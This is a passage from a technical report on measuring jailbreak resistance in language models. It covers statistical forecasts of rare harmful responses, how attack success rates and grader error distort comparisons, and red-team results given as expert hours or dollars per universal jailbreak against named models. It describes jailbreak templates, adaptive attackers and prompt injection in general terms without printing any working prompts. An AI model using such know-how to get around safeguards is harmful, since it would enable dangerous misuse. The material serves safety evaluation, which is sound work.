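Effort was difficult to measure. Some students reported the time they spent planning and others only the time they spent at the keyboard. Many ran programs for hours on several machines at once, and the researchers had no obvious way to add machine time to a person's working time. The time taken also depended on previous knowledge. One student had to look up the details of the most common method in manuals and took much longer than most of the others, who walked up to a workstation and tried it. The students also disagreed about what counted as a breach, and some reported only their most important successes.

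The system's owner knew about the experiment but noticed very little of it. The logs recorded more than 73,000 commands and programs run by the attackers, about 9% of everything that ran on the system in those weeks. The owner definitely responded to an attack only once, by changing back a password that an attacker had altered. The owner also shut the system down a few times because it was overloaded, sometimes by the attackers' programs.

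After more data came in from intrusion experiments, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) proposed that an attack has three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard methods, and have to invent their own once those run out. Breaches should be much more likely in the second phase than in the other two. *Security intrusion process* (1997), which proposes the same phases, attributes any breach in the learning phase mostly to luck.

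Jonsson and Olovsson found that the times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, as expected when the chance of a breach in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the attacker has already worked. They concluded that the usual methods for measuring reliability might apply to this phase. If so, an equivalent of the 3/*n* limit applies too, and after 300 hours of attack without a breach, the breach rate is probably below one per 100 hours.

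That limit would apply only to attackers of similar ability who were still working through standard methods. An attacker who has moved on to new ideas may need far more time for each breach, but nobody has prepared for those breaches. Jonsson and Olovsson offered the three phases as a hypothesis, and the students in the pilot attacked an ordinary system with modest security, on which they already had accounts. The results are better evidence that effort can be measured, with difficulty, than of how much effort it takes to break a current AI model, which red teams now measure directly.

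### Attackers who are already in the traffic

A refusal rate from real conversations already includes some attacks, because a popular chatbot attracts plenty of people who try to get around its refusals.

The reply is partly right, because traffic shows which known jailbreaks people are using and how often they work for someone who copies one and tries it once or twice. If a new jailbreak spreads widely, the developer can see it in the logs and respond. These common attempts may also cause a large share of the actual harm, and a test written without looking at traffic could easily leave some of them out.

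A random sample of user traffic contains even fewer jailbreak attempts than harmful requests in general. If one conversation in 10,000 includes a jailbreak attempt, a sample of 100,000 has about ten. Even if all ten failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

The developer could instead search all of its traffic for jailbreak attempts. That would find many more, but like any search for harmful requests, it would tend to miss the attempts that succeeded. Failed attempts are easier to find because the search can look for the model's refusals.

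A sample of ordinary traffic contains very little evidence of a skilled attacker. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a sample of 100,000 includes one in every 1,000. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts in separate conversations and succeeds once will, on average, contribute one conversation to the sample, and the successful one has a 0.1% chance of being included. An attacker who practised on another model first may need only one conversation on the service.

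Logs of past traffic don't include attacks that were developed later. *Securing Systems through Software Reliability Engineering* (Daughtrey, 2017) describes the chance of a successful attack as the product of the probabilities that the attacker has the necessary knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. Suppose one in ten people who want forbidden help from a model knows a method that works, one in ten of those has the skill to use it, one in ten of the remainder has the time and equipment, and one in ten of those cares enough to finish. Then one in 10,000 will succeed. If somebody publishes the method in a form that anyone can copy, the first two obstacles disappear and the success rate rises to one in 100, an increase that could not have been predicted from the previous month's traffic.

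Some attackers have been deterred from trying, perhaps because they expect the model to refuse, fear losing their account, or find it easier to use a different model. Their absence lowers the measured failure rate without making the model harder to break, and they may come back as soon as they hear that someone has succeeded. A small number of attacks in the logs can even mean that a system is easy to break. In the student experiment, activity had almost stopped after five weeks, and some students had lost interest because taking full control of the system was so easy.

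## Estimating the worst response from a sample

A count of refusals omits much of the information in a sample. A developer can also measure how likely the model was to give a harmful response to each prompt, then use the highest of those probabilities to estimate what would happen with more attempts or more prompts.

### Sending the same prompt again

The earlier calculation for an attacker who keeps sending the same prompt works for any probability. If each of *k* independent tries has a probability *p* of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is

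$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Two hypothetical models each give harmful responses 1% of the time, averaged over the many goals an attacker might have. The first fails 1% of the time on each goal, while the second fails 10% of the time on one goal in ten and never on the rest.

| Tries per goal | Goals broken, equal chances | Goals broken, unequal chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
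| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

For a given average chance of success, repeated attempts break the most goals when every goal has the same chance. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the share of goals that repetition alone can be expected to break. But the second model is worse if the goals it fails on are the dangerous ones, because almost anyone who makes 100 attempts at one of them will succeed.

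In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) used this spread in difficulty to forecast the results of a related attack, which tries many random variations of each prompt. He assumed that the logarithm of the success probability roughly follows a bell curve across prompts. For two small Qwen models and 400 harmful prompts, Biroli fitted the curve to 100 variations per prompt and predicted how many prompts would remain unbroken after up to 10,000 variations. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 2 for an earlier method. However, the fit used 300 responses to each variation, or 30,000 per prompt, more than the 10,000 it was forecasting.

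Biroli also explains why such attacks can seem to speed up after many tries. Once only the hardest prompt in a test set is left, the chance that every attempt on it has failed shrinks by the same proportion with each try, so the curve falls much faster. A larger test set would probably contain harder prompts and delay the drop, so the sudden fall may reflect the size of the test set rather than a weakness in the model.

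### What a single refusal can hide

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from Meta, 100 times each without changing the wording. When the model answered each request once, none of their three automatic graders found a success. When it answered each request 100 times, one of the researchers, reading informally, found at least one success for about 42% of the requests.

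The figure was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the grader. The grader that gave 100% only checked for refusal phrases, so it also counted incoherent replies. Repeated sampling increases the chance of a grader error as well as a model failure. If each goal gets 100 responses, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will flag at least one response for 63% of goals, even if the model never fails.

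We can't infer the chance of success on each try from the fact that 100 tries per request broke 42% of the 50 requests. If every request had the same chance, that chance would be about 0.5%, and 1,000 tries per request would break nearly all of them. If 21 requests had a 5% chance and the others had none, 100 tries would also break about 42%, but 1,000 tries could break only those 21.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. They compared these with a single response to each request under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text.

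| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one greedy try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many responses, even a very accurate grader can distort the result. If it wrongly flagged two responses in 100,000, it would flag at least one response to 18% of the requests, the same share as it flagged for Olmo-3-7B. The same error rate could not explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

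Kapoor and colleagues compute the probability of rare harmful responses instead of waiting for them to appear. A language model generates text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Starting from the prompt, the researchers keep at most the two most likely tokens at each step and follow every branch for eight steps, which gives up to 256 possible openings. The probability of an opening is the product of its eight token probabilities. Another model classifies each opening as harmful or not, and the researchers add up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

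They applied this to 100 harmful requests and four small models. All four models refused every request under greedy decoding, but the probability of a harmful opening was much higher for Mistral-7B (0.211) than for the two Qwen models (0.004) or Llama-3.1-8B (0.002).

If the judge is right, these figures are lower limits, because the method ignores every discarded branch. If the two most likely tokens together had 90% of the probability at each step, the 256 openings would cover only 43% of the total. The judge also sees only about six words of each response, often too few to contain any harmful detail. To check the measure, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 longer responses to each of 540 prompts per model and had a separate grader label them. Prompts with more hidden probability tended to produce more harmful responses, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

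### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

These measurements describe prompts that the researchers already had. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such measurements to forecast the worst result from a much larger set of prompts.

The first step is to measure each test prompt's probability of a harmful response, *f*(*x*) in the earlier notation. Researchers can do this by sampling many responses or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses has some probability of a harmful response, so the test prompts can be ranked even if none produced a failure.

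They then convert each probability *p* into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, shows that the maximum of many independent draws often follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel type, for which the chance of exceeding a high score *x* is

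$$1-e^{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}} \approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

where μ and β are constants. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in *x*, so for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They estimate *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

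The last step converts this score back into a probability, *p*. Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a harmful-response probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. Going from 0.1% to 1% multiplies −ln *p* by two-thirds, and the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase in prompts.

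| One prompt in | Has a harmful-response probability above |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 26% |

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers each of *n* prompts once. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

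### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They studied two Claude models and their versions from before safety training, using a test set of up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for as many as 90,000 others. Their method fits a line to the top ten test scores. They compared it with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores.

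The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the new prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When forecasting the highest probability, the extreme-value method was typically off by a factor of about 50 and the log-normal method by about 240. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence, and the log-normal method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

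Most of these errors concern tiny probabilities, since a model rarely writes one exact sentence. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled responses and counted any that contained a key piece of information about the topic. The forecast of the highest probability was typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of three for assuming that new prompts would be no worse than the worst test prompt. When no test prompt had a probability above 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this three times out of four. However, the experiment included only topics for which the first 100 prompts had all stayed below 50%, and the forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts.

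### When the worst prompts are a different kind

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the same forecast on real user messages marked as toxic in WildChat, the public collection described earlier. They measured the probability that the response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 messages to forecast the result for another 2,050, a set only about eight times as large, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

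They trace such errors partly to the shape of the tail. If the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, the forecast will be too low. A second cause is a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a family on which the model always fails, as with the invented system Cluster. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including one, while a million new prompts would include about ten. In the other 99% of tests, the ten highest scores all come from prompts outside the family, so the line fitted to them describes only prompts of that kind. Drawing the test prompts at random from the right distribution doesn't prevent this.

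No forecasting method can work if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its highest scores are easier to predict. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Lighter training on the toxic messages, which changed the model less, typically gave about a threefold improvement.

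### Estimating rare responses with fewer samples

Sampling thousands of responses to each prompt takes a lot of compute, which is partly why Jones and colleagues mostly relied on the probability of a single sentence. Angell and colleagues instead apply importance sampling to the responses. Testers can use the same reweighting on prompts when they know how often users send them.

They make a less safe copy of the model, sample responses from it, and correct for the change. If *P*(*y*) is the original model's probability of writing response *y*, *U*(*y*) is the copy's probability, and *h*(*y*) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* samples is

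$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i)}{U(y_i)}\, h(y_i)$$

A harmful response that the copy writes 1,000 times as often as the original counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The copy must produce harmful responses often, but they must be responses the original might plausibly write. Otherwise, a few responses with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues search for a copy that balances these two requirements.

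The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas 500 ordinary responses would most likely contain no failure. It requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial service.

To test whether such estimates can predict risk on unseen prompts, they had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. They used 30% of the resulting 7,725 prompts to predict the results for the rest. If *F*(τ) is the share of test prompts with a harmful-response probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds τ is

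$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

The predictions closely matched the results on the remaining prompts. But the split was random, so almost every request had paraphrases in both groups, and the remaining prompts contained few new subjects. Unlike the line fitted by Jones and colleagues, this formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst test prompt. For any τ above that prompt's probability, *F*(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero.

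### When someone optimises the prompt

All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the distribution that the developer sampled. The extreme-value method estimates the highest *f*(*x*) among *n* random draws from that distribution. This matches the worst-case risk only if the attacker also draws prompts at random from it. An attacker who favours unusual prompts may do much better, because the ratio *Q*(*x*)/*D*(*x*) can be enormous.

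Angell and colleagues collected paraphrases that were not attempts to get around refusals, yet these often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 versions. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response in 100 tries to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst paraphrases.

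An attacker who learns from the replies draws each new prompt from a different distribution, so we can no longer tell from the number of prompts how far into the tail the attack has reached. In the forecast table above, the worst of 1,000 random prompts has a harmful-response probability of about 1%. If an attacker needs only 20 attempts to find a prompt that random sampling would produce once in a million, that prompt's probability is 26%. The attacker may also find prompts that the original source would never produce, and the fitted line doesn't apply to those.

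Some search methods can find extreme responses and still estimate how probable they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach responses that only one prompt in 10,000 would produce. With as few as 200 prompts, they estimated how often models wrote extremely long responses. Their estimates changed substantially when they drew the random prompts from a different source, so each estimate applies to a model combined with a particular source of prompts. They note that ordinary automated red-teaming finds extreme failures but can't be used to estimate how probable they are.

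Jones and colleagues tested whether their forecasts could help an automated red-teamer decide whether to spend a fixed budget on prompts from a cheap model or on fewer prompts from a more expensive one. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model, they forecast which option would find the most dangerous prompt. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 cases, while always choosing the more common winner would have been right in 54%. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Neither model saw the target's replies, so the test compared two fixed sources of prompts. Jones and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for later research.

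*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares an adaptive attacker with the repetition formula. The attacker was a model that had ten turns to break the target and could see its earlier attempts. In the first tests, it did no better than the formula predicted for ten independent repeats of its first turn. An automated search for better attacker instructions then raised its success rate on a single turn from 20% to 26%. The formula could predict the effect of more tries at either rate, but not the increase in the rate itself.

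Kapoor and colleagues measured how much known jailbreak templates shift the hidden probability of a harmful opening. The table shows this probability for the plain requests and for the worst of 18 templates.

| Model | Plain requests | Worst of 18 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 |

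The Qwen models looked about as safe as Llama and much safer than Mistral on plain requests, but they were the weakest of the four models when the templates were used. A developer who had ranked the models by their hidden probabilities on plain requests would have badly misjudged how well the Qwen models resist attack, though four models are too few to establish how often this happens.

The measure was more useful for guiding an attack already under way. Kapoor and colleagues used it to decide which prompts an adaptive attacker should develop further. On three of four models, the attacker found a successful jailbreak at least as often as it did with the usual grader. On a small DeepSeek model, it found one in 73% of runs, compared with 64% with the usual grader. But when they also used the measure to choose the final prompt, only 32% of runs produced a working jailbreak.

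## What a red-team result measures

None of these forecasts covers an attacker who keeps improving the prompt, so developers and governments also have people attack the systems directly. The resulting score depends on which harmful goals the red team pursued, its access, skill and budget, which safeguards were on, who graded the responses and when the team stopped trying. Changing any one of these can give the same model a very different score.

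### Five results from one test

Suppose a red team has 50 harmful goals and makes 100 attempts at each, which takes 30 hours and costs $600. Of the 5,000 attempts, 150 succeed, and these achieve 12 of the 50 goals.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 150 of 5,000 | 3% |
| Goals broken within 100 attempts | 12 of 50 | 24% |
| Defender success over 100 attempts | 38 of 50 | 76% |
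| Time per broken goal | 30 hours / 12 | 2.5 hours |
| Cost per broken goal | $600 / 12 | $50 |

The first two measures are both called "attack success rate". *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a share of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published rates are actually shares of goals.

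The share of attempts that succeed can change tenfold depending on when the team stops working on a goal. Suppose the team had moved on to the next goal after each success. About one in eight attempts succeeded on the 12 goals that broke, so those goals would have taken roughly 100 attempts in total. The other 38 goals would still have taken 3,800. The team would then have had 12 successes in about 3,900 attempts, or 0.3% instead of 3%, while the share of goals broken would have stayed at 24%.

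Defender success, the share of goals on which every attempt fails, is most useful as a curve showing how it falls as the attack budget grows. OpenAI plots the results of its adaptive attackers this way. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the curve follows the repetition formula, and small differences in the success rate per attempt soon become large differences in defender success.

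OpenAI's results on prompt injection illustrate the size of this effect. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or other material it reads. In OpenAI's internal test, the average share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. Under the formula, that increase would raise a model's chance of resisting all of 100 attempts from 2% to 81%.

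Real curves usually fall more slowly because goals differ in difficulty. On 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI estimates a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 8.5% against Astra. After 100 attempts, Sol's figure could be anywhere from 27% to 88%, depending on how much difficulty varies between goals, and only a test with 100 attempts can narrow that range.

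### Hours to a break

Some testers report how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards, an idea that Littlewood and colleagues proposed for computer security in 1993. These testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a subject area rather than just one.

The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts tried to get help with biological misuse from each. They succeeded with the first in ten minutes, using a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. That was about 40 times the effort for an attack that worked about equally well.

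With only one break per system, luck could explain part of the gap. If breaks come at random and at a steady rate, the second of two equally hard systems would take at least 40 times as long to break as the first in about one comparison out of 41. The second system was therefore probably harder to break, but 40 is only a rough estimate of how much harder.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on what the attacker wants. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's testing, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The news site The Decoder reported that in spring 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged.

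These are hours of expert work, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. It also cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. But it found that its universal jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models without safeguards.

### Money to a break

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has worked out what it costs to break each of four models under nearly identical conditions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through the interfaces that paying customers use, so the developers' safeguards were on. Their attacks used 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

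The attacks were 1,500 templates built from known components, mostly adapted from public sources. A computer assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. To save money, the team first tried each template on eight goals per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new goals. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72, and called it universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

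| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random templates | Among 500 expert templates | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The cost per universal jailbreak is what the team spent on fees for using a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the team found. It excludes the work of building the toolkit, so it is more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. It would halve if the developer halved its prices, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

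A second method estimates the cost to an attacker who tests templates one at a time and stops at the first reliable one. Depending on the area, that cost is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology. If the attacker skips the quick first test and tries every template on about 100 goals, the cost rises to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini, but the ranking of the models stays the same.

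Skill made a bigger difference than any of these choices. About 6% of the random templates were universal against Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. Random and expert templates did best in the same areas, so Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

Biology was the exception, since no template was universal there for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), incorrectly describes a $58 attack as working on Grok in every area tested.

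The finding of no universal jailbreak in biology may partly reflect errors by the grader. Human reviewers found that it had missed 20 of 60 successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, a template that worked on every biology goal would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The threshold was still reachable, because ten expert templates had cleared it against the older Grok 4.3. The biology defences were also real, since both Grok 4.5 and Gemini blocked most plain biology requests before the model answered.

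### Why success rates from different studies rarely compare

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately.

Their main example of a failure on the first condition is a study that reported success on 89% of goals for its own attack and 31% for a rival attack. The new attack could produce 392 responses per goal and submit the best one, while the rival attack got only one response. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives at least one success 98% of the time. The new attack may be better, but we can't tell from those two success rates.

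Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeated requests succeed without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, each with about the same number of tries, the best had a success rate of 88% against this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so this comparison is also rough, but a jailbreak should at least do better than repeating the plain request.

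Unequal budgets can change which attack looks better. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on one model, allowing one up to 25 responses per goal and the other only one. The first attack led by 32 percentage points, but it trailed by 50 points when both were limited to five responses per goal. The change also altered how the first attack searched, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal.

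The goals can differ just as much. The 160 requests in the study of 17 jailbreaks were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Answering such requests raises the success rate even though the model has done nothing wrong.

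Even when the goals and budget are the same, red-team results depend heavily on the grader. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or relied on the grading model to classify outputs as harmful.

To see how much this matters, they had eight graders from those papers label the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two Llama models under the same attack. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand.

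| Labelled by | Llama 2 responses counted as successes | Llama 3 responses counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 looks safer than the other model in the second row and less safe in the third. HarmBench missed many of the successful attacks on Llama 3 that asked for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation, which scores the response without the request, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The other six graders found almost no difference between the models.

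All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The other 112 mattered so much because successes were rare, and most of the successes the researcher had identified were among those 112. Every grader agreed that a much stronger attack beat the first one, but their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

Graders disagreed even more in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, where one attack scored 96% with a grader that looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% with a grader that also checked how specific and convincing the answer was. In a sample of 50 replies from one model, 31 only restated the request, which neither refuses it nor helps an attacker.

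Using the same grader for two systems doesn't make their attack success rates comparable if the grader makes different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems fail half the time and the grader correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. The grader might catch 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flag 30% of its safe responses, but catch 76% of the second system's failures and wrongly flag 16% of its safe responses. The measured success rates would then be 60% and 46%, although the true rate for both is 50%.

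FAR.AI's comparison avoids most of these problems, because the goals, templates and grader were the same for all four models. The grader missed a similar share of successes on Gemini (25%) and the older Grok (23%). The team couldn't measure the grader's miss rate on earlier Claude and GPT models, because people found no successful jailbreaks in the 200 responses they checked. Grading errors of this size could change the exact counts, but they are very unlikely to explain a difference between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none.

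### When the red team finds nothing

The 3/*n* rule applies to the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If none of 1,000 random templates is universal, probably less than 0.3% of the pool they came from is, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would have to try more than 300 templates on average to find one. Using a similar calculation, Timm and colleagues estimate with 95% confidence that finding a universal template would cost the attacker at least $14,200, if one exists.

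The $14,200 lower limit comes from the second costing method, while the $58 and $278 come from the first. If we use the second method for every figure, the gap is at least 69-fold for Grok and at least 24-fold for Gemini in the areas where the team broke them. Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 lower limit in biology, so we can't tell from it which of the four models is the hardest to break there.

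The limit applies only to attackers who search the same pool in the same way. FAR.AI left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies, because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which the UK institute had jailbroken in six hours a few months earlier. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours.

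These findings are compatible because the institute's experts could develop new attacks, and OpenAI had changed its safeguards by the time FAR.AI ran its test. When a red team fails to break a system, the effort it spent is therefore a lower limit on what similar attackers would need, and that limit holds only until someone finds a better method.

A red team's failure to find a jailbreak is more reassuring if the team is good. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a system has a universal jailbreak that a skilled criminal could find. If a weak team would find such a jailbreak one time in five, its failure lowers our estimate only to 44%. If a strong team would find it nine times in ten, its failure lowers the estimate to 9%.

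A developer can check a red team's strength by also having it attack a system with known weaknesses. FAR.AI's test included a check of this kind, since the templates that failed against Claude and GPT worked hundreds of times against the other two models. This shows that the toolkit worked, but it may still lack the kinds of attack to which Claude and GPT are most vulnerable.

### Repaired jailbreaks and cheaper attacks

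After a red team reports a jailbreak, the developer usually tries to block it and then tests the system against it again. OpenAI also tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they haven't become vulnerable again. Passing these tests shows that the repairs work, but it is weak evidence that the system would resist jailbreaks nobody has reported.

Suppose a system has 20 jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, and a red team would need an hour on average to find the first. The team finds five and the developer blocks them. A retest with those five gives a success rate of zero, down from 100%. But 15 remain, and a new team would need 80 minutes on average to find one, only a third longer than before.

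OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks that the UK institute reported for GPT-5.6 and took measures against them before the release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. For GPT-5.5, a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final safeguards worked. A fairer test of a repair uses attackers who had no part in finding the original problem. OpenAI does something similar for Astra. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks come from an attacker model that OpenAI didn't use to produce training data.

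A developer's list of open problems may also be shorter than the list outsiders could put together. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

Attacks that once took hours of expert work can be automated. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such methods are still expensive because they need many queries to the target, but anyone who has the program can run it without the skill needed to write it. A figure of seven expert hours or $14,200 should therefore be dated, since it can fall even if the system doesn't change.

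### If every system can be broken

The UK institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. A sceptic could conclude that worst-case testing is pointless because every system breaks given enough effort. Even Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was until recently pessimistic about defending models against people who want to do serious harm, according to the podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

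A red-team result is useful as a measure of how much effort it takes to break a system, though the sceptic is right that "can it be broken?" is a poor question. If most people who want forbidden help give up within an hour, a system that takes seven hours to break stops nearly all of them, while one that takes ten minutes stops hardly any. Longer attacks also give the developer more time to notice a suspicious account and close it.

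Jailbreaks also differ in how many areas they work in. In FAR.AI's test, most of the universal jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one of the five areas, while many of those found by the expert worked in three or more. A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards on explosives may not get past those on biology.

The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is also hard to predict from how capable the model is. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between models' scores on a hard science test and their resistance to attack; the scores accounted for about 10% of the variation. It attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards. Even defences that eventually fail can delay the point at which dangerous help becomes easy to get and widely available, giving governments and others time to prepare.

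However, later attackers can copy a published jailbreak without repeating the work of finding it, at least until the developer blocks it. Someone who fails to get help with a chemical weapon from Claude Fable 5 can also try Grok 4.5, so strong safeguards on one model offer much less protection when a similarly capable model is available for $58.

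## Benchmark and red-team results for the same systems

Several teams have each tested a system first on plain requests or ordinary traffic and then under attack. Comparing the two scores shows more directly how well the first predicts the second. The table lists the main pairs of results, and its last column shows whether classifiers or other defences were in place during the attack.

| System | Date | Plain, natural or published requests | Under attack | Attack budget | Safeguards |
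|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with Constitutional Classifiers | February 2025 | 0.38 points more refusals in user traffic | One universal jailbreak | About 3,700 hours | On |
| Claude with Constitutional Classifiers++ | January 2026 | 0.05% of user traffic refused | No universal jailbreak | Over 1,700 hours | On |
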